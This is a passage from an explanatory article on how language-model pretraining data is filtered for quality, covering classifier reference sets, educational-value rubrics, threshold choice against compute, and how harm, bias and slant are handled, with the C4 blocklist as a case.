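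The classifier's scores produced no such order. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided web pages into bands by their OpenOrca score, the average bands were better conditioned than both the lowest 30% and the top 5%. A model trained on average-scoring pages could therefore predict the highest-scoring pages better than a model trained on those pages. The researchers suggest that the average bands may simply be more varied.

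The test is demanding and captures only one meaning of quality. A set of chemistry lessons may be excellent without helping a model predict gossip. Failing the test therefore doesn't make the filter useless, and the gains on ARC-Easy remain. But the failure is a reason not to treat a page that scores 0.9 as better text in general than one that scores 0.6.

### What the choice of reference set decides

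Since the examples replace the definition of quality, a developer who changes them changes what quality means. Li and colleagues trained classifiers with four reference sets. For each classifier, they kept the 10% of web pages it scored highest and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on them.

| Reference set | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
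| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages shared on Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0% |

MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25% and the right-hand column contains little information. The average over 22 tasks is more useful, and the winning set leads by 3.5 points on it.

That set combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and replies, with text from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It contains no encyclopedia articles, newspapers or books. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the combination as mostly instruction and question-and-answer text. The classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that read like answers to questions.

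Most benchmark tasks are questions as well, which may account for part of the lead. Copied test questions are a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and another benchmark, HellaSwag, and a new model trained without them scored no lower. However, a filter can favour text in the style of a benchmark without letting through any of its questions.

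Other developers have since reused the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), which documents a training set, combines it with a second classifier whose good examples are synthetic texts and pages that a language model rated as educational. Both classifiers produce a quality score, but the first measures resemblance to helpful answers, while the second mixes resemblance to synthetic text with educational value.

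Seo and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' classifier and read the documents at both extremes. They found many well-written texts, especially news, among those with a 0% probability of belonging to the reference set. One text listed what fashion and cosmetics brands had donated during the COVID-19 pandemic. The likelihood ratio explains this, because news is common in ordinary web text and almost absent from OpenHermes and ELI5, so p_LQ is high and p_HQ is close to zero.

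Many documents with a 100% probability were nonsense. Seo and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate symbols with the reference set, since OpenHermes contains a lot of code and mathematics, and that the classifier was too small to tell working code from a jumble of symbols. Another possible explanation is that the score depends only on the ratio of p_HQ to p_LQ, so a jumble can score highly even if it is extremely improbable in both collections. If p_HQ is one in a trillion and p_LQ is one in a quadrillion, r is 1,000 and the score is above 0.99, although the page resembles nothing in the reference set. Seo and colleagues don't report how common such cases are, and they were arguing for a rival filter. But the nonsense documents they found were at the very top of the ranking, so even the strictest threshold would keep them.

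Less visible features can also affect the score. Nait Saada and colleagues noticed that OpenOrca texts are shorter than most web pages and that their classifier gave shorter texts higher scores as a result. Selecting the OpenOrca texts by length did not remove the effect, which disappeared only when they chose comparison web pages of similar length. A developer can correct this once somebody notices it, but a classifier may use other accidental differences nobody has thought to look for.

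### The filter behind GPT-3

The practice is older than question-and-answer reference sets. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used a classifier that compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their version distinguished reference texts from ordinary web pages with 91.7% accuracy.

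They applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Professional news generally scored higher than the students' articles, as expected, since British and American news sites supplied much of the Reddit part of the reference set. The classifier based on OpenHermes and ELI5 gave some news articles a score of zero. The two classifiers scored different articles, so the comparison is loose, but the likelihood ratio implies such a reversal when a developer removes news from the reference set.

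Within the school newspapers, topic and style had a large effect on the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using a first- or second-person pronoun such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

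Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, so a strict threshold would remove more student writing from poor and rural places. Each effect was small (doubling local home values, for example, was associated with a one-point rise), and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with three human judgements of quality:

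- **Factual reliability.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. With so many articles, a difference of any size should have shown up. The labels apply to outlets, though, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true articles.
- **Exam grades.** For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the filter's scores correlated with the examiners' grades at only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are scored 67 points above those on the question used for comparison.
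- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer Prize-winning non-fiction and novels scored well, but winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

Grades and prizes have their own biases, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, so a mismatch between the filter's scores and any one of them would prove little. The filter's failure to separate reliable from unreliable news is more serious. Developers trust Wikipedia and newspapers partly because editors check the facts, but the filter detects only their vocabulary and style, which an unreliable outlet can copy.

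### Educational value as points on a rubric

The alternative is to write the definition down, as Parmar and colleagues did. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus published in 2024, popularized a version in which a large language model replaces the human raters and scores sample pages on a written rubric. A small classifier trained on those scores then rates the whole corpus, and developers usually keep pages that score at least 3 out of 5.

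The prompt asks whether a page could be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". The model adds up points, justifies the total in at most 100 words and gives the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint it in full. In shortened form, the conditions are:

| Point | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The page gives some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. |
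| 2 | It touches on education but does not closely match educational standards; it may be superficial or disorganised. |
| 3 | It suits teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula; it is coherent, though perhaps incomplete. |
| 4 | It is highly useful up to grade-school level, clear and consistent, with little irrelevant material and no overly advanced concepts. |
| 5 | It is outstanding for primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and nothing complex or off-topic. |

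The prompt describes the scale as additive, but the second condition describes a flawed page, one that "does not align closely with educational standards". An excellent textbook chapter has no such flaw, so a literal reader would have to withhold that point and could never give the chapter a five. The labelling model must instead treat the conditions as levels and pick the highest one that fits. Most people would probably do the same, but two careful raters could disagree about whether to add up points or pick a level.

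The rubric also combines several properties that the table at the start of this section lists separately. It gives credit for subject matter, coherence, writing style and the absence of advertising, and it limits difficulty. A clear and accurate lecture on quantum mechanics can't earn the last two points because its concepts are too advanced for children. A developer who wants a model that can do university physics would have to change the rubric or find advanced texts another way.

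Like Parmar and colleagues' definition, the rubric does not include truth as a criterion. The museum page with Doctor Hale might get three points as material for a lesson on misleading advertising, if the labelling model's score reflects the curator's note. A clear lesson with the wrong dates for a war could get all five points, unless the model deducted some for the error even though the rubric doesn't call for it.

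In one example from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's paper, an educational classifier gave a high score, 4.17, to a description of a classroom exercise on binary code. The text explains who could use the exercise, suggests it for homework or for pupils who finish early, and credits the clip art, but it teaches nothing about binary code. The page is about education, but a model that trains on it learns what teachers look for in a worksheet rather than how to read a binary number.

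The small classifier also limits how much text can be scored at once. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. All three build on a language model with 110 million parameters that can take in 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat less than 400 English words. Text beyond that limit can't affect the score unless the developer splits the document and scores each part.

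### Style without substance

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much of the educational score depends on style. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. The rewriting was only meant to test the classifiers, not to amend training data. They then scored both versions of each page.

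| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages rising from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figures in the last column come from the body of the paper, but the abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, so the range is more reliable than the exact figure for any one classifier. A second experiment used 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in all of them.

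Part of this increase is legitimate under the rubric, which rewards clear organisation and consistent style. A teacher may well find a tidy page more useful than a jumbled one. The rewriting model also sometimes broke its instructions. For example, it added a sentence to the end of the worksheet description recommending the exercise to educators, although that page's score hardly changed.

The individual cases are harder to defend. The classifier gave 0.52 to a description of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version adds a heading, calls the writer "a user" and reports the same facts, but it scored 2.76, which rounds to 3, enough to pass the usual threshold. A similar rewrite raised the score of an invitation to reply to a haiku from −0.04 to 1.79. Readers learn no more from either rewrite than from the original. These examples may not be typical, since this classifier's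 mean score rose by only 0.30, but there will be many like them among the billions of pages a filter handles.

The fault could lie with the small classifier or with the large model whose scores it copies. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the rubric to students in a master's course and had three students rate each of 100 documents. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that much of the problem comes from the labels.

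That is plausible, but 0.77 is not an estimate for ordinary web pages. They drew the documents from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap comes from pages where style had already had an unusual effect on the classifier. They also balanced the sample so that every score from the labelling model was equally common. They don't report how well the students agreed with one another, so some of the difference could reflect different readings of the rubric.

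Whether inflated scores matter depends on how the developer uses them. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares language models as raters on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemma-3-27B-IT was among the worst at matching human raters' scores, but it put the documents in nearly the right order. If a labelling model adds 0.77 to every score, a developer who keeps the top 10% still keeps the same pages, but one who keeps every page with at least 3 points also keeps pages that people would have scored below 3. The effect of style is more damaging because it changes the order, putting the tea review above more educational pages.

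Educational value also differs from usefulness for benchmarks, although filtering for it can produce good training data. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and another on their own selection of answer-like pages, using 280 billion tokens for each. The FineWeb-Edu model had a benchmark average of 41.9 and an MMLU accuracy of 37.3%, against 48.9 and 50.8% for the other model. The corpora differ in more than the classifier, including how their developers extracted and deduplicated the text, so the definition of quality may not explain the whole gap. However, *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, ranks FineWeb-Edu among the best two of four datasets in its own comparison.

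### Several scores instead of one

If quality has several components, a developer can score them separately. propella-1, from February 2026, labels each document with 18 properties instead of a single quality score. A developer could then keep a railway timetable for its facts and a horoscope for its grammar, or reject either for a stated reason.

Separate scores are worth having only if they differ. In Edu-QuRating, from September 2026, a document passes if it reaches the median on each of three scores. Half of all documents would pass if the scores always agreed, and 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½) would pass if they were independent. The actual share is 16.12%, much closer to the figure for independent scores.

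A rough calculation turns this into a correlation. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the share above all three medians is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ) / 4π.

Setting this equal to 0.1612 gives a ρ of about 0.15. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a document's place on one scale is a weak predictor of its place on the others. A single quality score would hide most of these differences.

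The developer still has to make one decision about each document, and the scores don't determine how they should be combined. Suppose the horoscope gets 5 for form and 1 for density of information, while the timetable gets 1 and 5. With equal weights, both average 3. If form counts for 60%, the horoscope gets 3.4 and the timetable 2.6, and if density counts for 60%, those results are reversed. A rule that requires at least 3 on each scale removes both. Such a rule also tends to remove more documents as scales are added. If ten scores were independent and a document had to exceed the median on each, fewer than one document in a thousand would pass.

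*Gaperon* gives a simple example of this choice. Its developers sorted French web pages by perplexity into head, middle and tail groups, and used a classifier to rate their quality as high, medium or low. They kept pages from the head group with a high or medium rating and pages from the middle group with a high rating, 715 billion tokens in all. This rule excluded pages that were second-best on both measures, though nothing in the measures requires the line to fall there. The classifier's ratings were also uncertain, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 75%.

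A developer who doesn't want to choose the weights by hand can train models on different combinations and keep the combination that gives the best benchmark results. This makes the choice reproducible, but quality then means usefulness for those benchmarks again, and whoever picks the benchmarks indirectly sets the weights. Nait Saada and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which selecting pages for their similarity to a benchmark improved results on that benchmark but reduced more general ability.

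Another option is to publish the scores and let whoever trains the model decide how to weight them, as Common Crawl does with the quality and category labels from IBM. A company building a physics tutor and a museum building a guide to old advertisements could then select different pages from the same archive. Gururangan and colleagues would probably approve, since they argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose and that the right texts depend on what the model is for. They ask developers to state why they included a source, even if the only reason was that it was available or that it raised a score.

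## When stricter filtering helps the model and when it does not

Many developers would reply that the definition of quality hardly matters. A filter exists to produce a better model, so if the model improves, nobody needs to say what quality is. This defence replaces a dispute about words with an experiment, but it needs three premises:

1. There is one measure of "better".
2. Small trial runs predict large ones. (Nobody can afford to train a full-sized model for every candidate filter.)
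3. The threshold that works best in one setting also works best in others.

### Better at one task and worse at another

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently prepared corpora. In one group of experiments, they removed pages from C4, a collection of English web text, using either of two classifiers. One was a Google quality classifier that used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference set, and the other was Perspective API, which rates toxicity. They then compared how well the resulting models and a model trained on all of C4 answered questions from several fields.

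| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | All questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild threshold | 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| Lowest quality, strict threshold | 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% |
| Most toxic, mild threshold | 95% | −0.7% | −0.6% |
| Most toxic, strict threshold | 61% | −2.7% | −1.4% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

The quality filter helped on average but hurt on questions about books, even though books were part of its reference set. The toxicity filter hurt on average. Having less text to train on can't explain this difference, because a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%.

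The two filters also had opposite effects on toxic language. Quality filtering made models better at recognising it and more likely to produce it, and toxicity filtering did the reverse. The models that recognised toxic language best had trained without the least toxic pages. A company that builds a moderation tool and a company that builds a homework helper would therefore pick different filters from the same results. (Perspective API both removed the toxic pages and graded the models' output, so its blind spots affect the measurement as well as the filter.)

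Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, built a filter that depends on which tests are chosen. They took examples from a set of benchmarks and ranked 10 million web pages by similarity to each example. A page's score was its best rank across all the examples. They trained a small classifier to predict these scores, applied it to the whole corpus and kept the top 10% of tokens.

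With only MMLU, a set of exam questions, as the target, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.0% on MMLU and 59.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With LAMBADA as the target, the model scored 75.5% on LAMBADA and 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing.

Using many benchmarks at once reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mizrahi and colleagues designed their filter to target ten common benchmarks and compared it with Li and colleagues' filter, which favours pages that read like answers to questions. Mizrahi and colleagues' model scored higher on those ten benchmarks (66.5 against 64.8) but lower on 39 others (44.2 against 46.3). Either comparison alone could mislead someone about which filter does better on the other set of benchmarks.

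Some developers want filtering to raise a model's loss in a particular domain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters meant to make a model worse in a chosen "forget" domain. To measure success, the researchers estimate how much compute an unfiltered run would need to reach the filtered model's loss in that domain, then divide it by the compute the filtered run used. A smaller ratio means the filter worked better.

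### Over-filtering and Goodhart's law

Even with a fixed set of tests, a stricter filter can make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) imitated the filter used on GPT-3's training data, with settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the results. Every selection contained 40 gigabytes of text, so the models trained on different pages but the same amount of text.

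As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Some tasks showed no clear trend. Most of the others had a turning point, but it came at a different strictness for each task, and the strictest filter was almost never the best.

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it to control something. A web page can score highly because it is good or because it superficially resembles the reference set. Stricter thresholds increasingly favor the second kind of page.

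Suppose that a page's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. Pages with score *s* then have an average true quality of *s*/2, so a stricter threshold raises the average quality of the remaining pages by half as much as it raises their average score. Errors of this kind make the gains from stricter filtering smaller than the scores would imply, but they don't turn gains into losses.

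Gao's second experiment suggests that strict filtering hurt the model because the filter's errors depended on subject and style, so it removed some kinds of text more than others. The experiment measured how many of the selected pages resembled books or medical abstracts. The share of book-like pages stayed about constant until the filter discarded roughly 60% of the corpus, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts dropped even earlier. Accuracy on LAMBADA, whose passages are similar to those books, also fell, but only at a stricter setting.

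### The best threshold changes with compute

Researchers measure the compute of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models with between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web corpus called Nemotron-CC, and fitted curves to the results:

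| Compute | Best share of tokens to keep |
|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | 3% |
| Around 10²² FLOP | 10% |
| Above 10²³ FLOP (extrapolated) | 30% |

A developer who ran all the trials at 10²⁰ FLOP would choose the 3% filter, then use it in a large run where it was no longer the best. Trials at several sizes would give some warning, because the strict filter's advantage shrinks as compute grows. Small runs can therefore inform the choice for a large one, but the developer has to extrapolate the trend instead of reusing the filter that did best in the small runs.

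The fitted trend is

best share (in per cent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *C* is the compute in FLOP. Ten times as much compute raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different curve may fit better near that end. Also, 100% here doesn't mean the raw web. The developers of Nemotron-CC had already cleaned it and removed near-duplicates, and almost a third of its tokens come from pages that a language model rewrote.

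Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. In their own tests, the best share varied with compute but in no clear direction once they allowed for noise, and they suspect that the trend depends on extrapolation. However, the largest run they list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, used just under 10²¹ FLOP, and 3% is still the best share at that compute in Mizrahi and colleagues' results. The two studies also score pages differently, so the absence of a trend in one is weak evidence against the trend in the other.

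Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether training on clean text helps a model to predict scrambled text, and repeated the test with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The training mixtures ranked in mostly the same order at each size. This supports using small trials for this one definition of quality, tested on artificially scrambled pages, but it doesn't show that they can find the best threshold for a real filter.

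### When no filter beats every filter

These experiments assume plenty of text and limited compute. Developers of the largest models may soon be limited by text instead. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC has 630 billion tokens, so training on 15 trillion tokens from that tenth alone would mean repeating it about 24 times.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which corpus gives the lowest loss if the developer can use a model of any size and train it for as long as training helps. They could not train repeatedly on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it.

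| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Pages that do not largely repeat themselves | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and similar ones | 13% | 87 |
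| DCLM-Baseline | Pages left after RefinedWeb, deduplication and Li and colleagues' classifier | 2.1% | 14 |

A model of 15 million parameters did better with any of the first four filters than with the unfiltered sample, which showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually led to lower loss than all five filters, and this happened earlier in larger models. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample reached the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37.

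Because 14 million tokens may be too few for any large model, Mohri and colleagues also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had. It still did worse than the unfiltered sample and the looser filters, so the result doesn't depend on a very small corpus. The test wasn't meant to remove the difference in size, since a strict filter always leaves less text.

They then deliberately made the sample worse by adding two kinds of text. One was random strings built from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. The other was more web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample.

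Adding either random strings or shuffled pages hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the random strings did little damage, and the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the original sample, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text, which was still improving when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues explain that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. The shuffled pages hurt only the model's predictions of a document's first word, when it cannot yet tell whether the text is in order.

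Why should size make such a difference? Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified linear model as an explanation. Suppose that the data contain *ρ* independent patterns, some useful and some junk, and that the model can store *r* of them. The lowest error it can reach is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ρ + noise,

where each σ² measures how much one pattern contributes to the error if the model leaves it out, starting with the largest. A small model has to leave some patterns out, so junk can crowd out something useful. Once *r* is at least *ρ*, the sum disappears and junk costs nothing. Real language models aren't linear, so this only illustrates how capacity could matter.

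### The extrapolation to all of Common Crawl

With larger samples, models needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results than the filtered dataset RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters reached that point after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest sample.

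Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to estimate the compute at which training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens, drawn from all of Common Crawl before 2023, would produce a better model than training on its RefinedWeb version. Assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and assuming four passes through the pool both gave about 10³⁰ FLOP. They cite an estimate that the largest training runs today use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one two-thousandth as much, and a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

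The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring because they imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, it is enough to train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates extrapolate from samples that differ in size by a factor of only 15 to a full pool 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. Some of the crossing points are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped too early.

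The estimate also covers only RefinedWeb, because the larger comparisons took too much compute to repeat for every filter, so it can't show whether or when the full pool would beat DCLM-Baseline or a future filter. The experiments used small samples, which contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and pages from before 2023, which contain little machine-written text. Mohri and colleagues tested neither post-training nor mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce, and by the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP, that includes every developer today.

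### What a lower loss does not measure

Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly as loss on two curated collections, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. This makes their result more impressive in one respect, because tests on curated English text ought to favour curated English training text, yet even the English filter lost. Results on three sets of benchmark questions were noisier but similar.

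These measures still do not test whether a model insults people or repeats falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues make an exception to their conclusion for false text that otherwise looks like good text. A model of any size will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if its training texts repeat the claim often enough.

They argue that such text is rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported it and 0.23 refuted it, and the results for the other three subjects were even more favourable. But subjects like astronomy and genetics are an easy case, because few people have a reason to publish false answers to exam questions about them.

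Their paper also has a formula for when a filter helps with facts. Suppose that a model answers a question by a kind of vote among similar training texts. Let *p* be the share of those texts that give the right answer, *a* the share of wrong texts that the filter keeps, and *b* the share of right texts that it keeps. The filter lowers the loss on that question by

−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) *a*/*b*).

If 90% of the texts are right and the filter keeps 10% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, the loss falls by about 0.05. If it keeps 1% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, the loss rises by about 0.10. If it keeps both at the same rate, the loss stays the same. This last case may be realistic, since Gururangan and colleagues found that a GPT-3-style filter scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally.

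### What performance can settle

A developer can use training runs to rank filters once the tests, pool of text, model size and compute are fixed. The runs can also show that a filter isn't worth using in a given setting. In Mohri and colleagues' comparison, for example, at least two other versions of the sample beat the repetition filter at every level of compute.

A filter can improve a model without reliably recognising the kind of text it is meant to select. Mizrahi and colleagues compared a simple word-based classifier with a 302-million-parameter language model at picking out benchmark-like pages. The language model was more accurate, at 82.4% against 75.4%, but its selection led to a benchmark average of 61.6, against 62.2 for the simpler classifier. Similarly, the shuffled pages lowered the loss even though no reader would call them good text.

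Performance also can't resolve a question that the tests don't cover. A developer who cares about pages like the museum's cigarette advertisement could add a test, perhaps a question about whether Doctor Hale was a real doctor. But somebody would first have to decide that a model should learn the advertisement together with its correction, and training results can't settle that choice.

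## Harm and bias: what one document shows and what only the corpus shows

The words "harm" and "bias" cover at least three different problems, though developers often mention them together as if one filter could deal with both. Suppose a city has a poor district called the Marsh, and "marshie" is an insulting name for its residents.

A forum post that says marshies should be driven out of the city is offensive, and a reader can see this from the post alone. The same is usually true of dangerous content, such as instructions for making a poison. A newspaper column claiming that people from the Marsh can't hold down a job contains no insult, but a careful reader can still tell from the column alone that it expresses a stereotype, a generalisation that gives a whole group the same trait.

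Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 pages mentioning the Marsh accurately report a crime there, and that no page insults or generalises about anybody. A model trained on these pages will still tend to continue a sentence about the Marsh by mentioning a crime such as burglary. This is slant, which means that the corpus as a whole favours one view. Here it favours one picture of a district, but in politics it more often favours one side of a contested question.

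### Why slant belongs to the corpus

No rule for single documents can define slant, and the Marsh is enough to show why:

1. A rule for single documents reads one page and gives a verdict on it. The verdict is the same whatever else the corpus contains.
2. Corpus A has 900 crime reports from the Marsh and 100 pages about its schools and choirs. Corpus B has 100 of the same crime reports and 900 pages about schools and choirs.
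3. A developer who wants the two subjects to be equally common should remove crime reports from A and keep every one of them in B.
4. Some reports are in both corpora. The right decision about them differs between A and B, so no rule of the kind described in step 1 can get both right.

If the developer first counts the reports and then chooses a stricter or looser rule for each corpus, the developer has identified the slant by counting, and the rule only carries out a decision already made.

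Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found this kind of slant in C4, the corpus that Longpre and colleagues filtered. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, they counted positive and negative words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs with "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in articles from the New York Times and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. The gap can only be measured across many paragraphs, and many of the negative ones presumably report real wars. A question-answering model built on C4 showed the same slant when it had to choose between two people of different ethnicities, for example which was more likely to be a bad driver, though Dodge and colleagues did not show that the word counts caused this.

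A single document can be one-sided, and a program can look for this. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and asked them in the prompt whether a document presents only one side of an issue. But one-sided documents don't necessarily make a slanted corpus. Five hundred pamphlets for rent control and 500 against it lean neither way as a whole, while the 900 crime reports lean heavily even though each is fair.

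Trying to remove every one-sided document can create slant. On a test set of news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 of each, and the classifier labels the rest as neutral. Removing the articles it identifies would leave 410 left-leaning articles and 250 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.64 to 1 in a corpus that was balanced before.

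### Use and mention

Offensive content seems easier, since it is there on the page. The trouble is that the same word can do different jobs:

| Sentence | What the writer does with the word |
|---|---|
| Never let a room to marshies. | Uses it as an insult |
| The tribunal heard that the landlord had refused to house "marshies". | Quotes somebody else's insult |
| Marshie born, marshie bred, and I wouldn't live anywhere else. | Reclaims it (uses it with pride) |
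| "Marshie" first appeared in print in 1871, in a police report. | Studies it |

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A writer who uses "marshie" is talking about people, while one who mentions it is talking about the word or about what somebody else said. The tribunal report and the history of the word mention it rather than use it.

This helps a lot with court reports, dictionaries and the museum's cigarette advertisement, but it doesn't separate harmful text from harmless. The proud sentence is a use, so a filter that removed all uses would remove it. But "My grandfather said never to trust a marshie, and he was right" quotes an insult and endorses it. Whether the proud sentence is harmless also depends on whether its writer comes from the Marsh, which may not be clear from the page.

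Distinguishing texts by the writer's purpose is nearly useless for dangerous content. A working recipe for a poison is as dangerous in a court exhibit as in a manual. A developer therefore needs at least two rules for harm, one that considers the writer's purpose and one that mostly ignores it.

Counterspeech often repeats a hateful or false claim to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers handle it, using pairs of texts from published datasets. In one pair, a post calls a COVID-19 vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply calls this claim inaccurate. Both texts contain the same words, so a classifier that reacts to those words will flag both.

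OpenAI's GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It did better when asked directly whether a text was hateful or misleading, wrongly flagging 9% and 10% of the replies. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech and missed 37% of the hate speech itself. (The margins of error for hate speech are wide, between 5 and 9 points either way for these figures.)

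GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies more often when it had also confused mention with use (15.8% of those replies, compared with 4.5% of the others). Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Much stronger models exist now, but the small classifiers that score whole corpora are closer in capability to Perspective API than to the best language model.

### Word lists and the case of C4

Filtering with a blocklist of words takes no account of the writer's purpose. The developers of C4 removed every document that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. That use is sensible because failing to suggest a word does little harm, whereas filtering a corpus with the same list discards whole documents.

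The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

Length alone could explain much of this. If each token has the same small probability *p* of being on the list, a document of *n* tokens survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 5,000, a page of 430 tokens survives 92% of the time, a page of 1,400 tokens 76% of the time, and a novel of 100,000 tokens almost never, however decent it is. Real words don't occur independently, but the rule is clearly much stricter on long documents.

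Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mention a sexual orientation, and it removed documents in African American English far more often than those in most other English.

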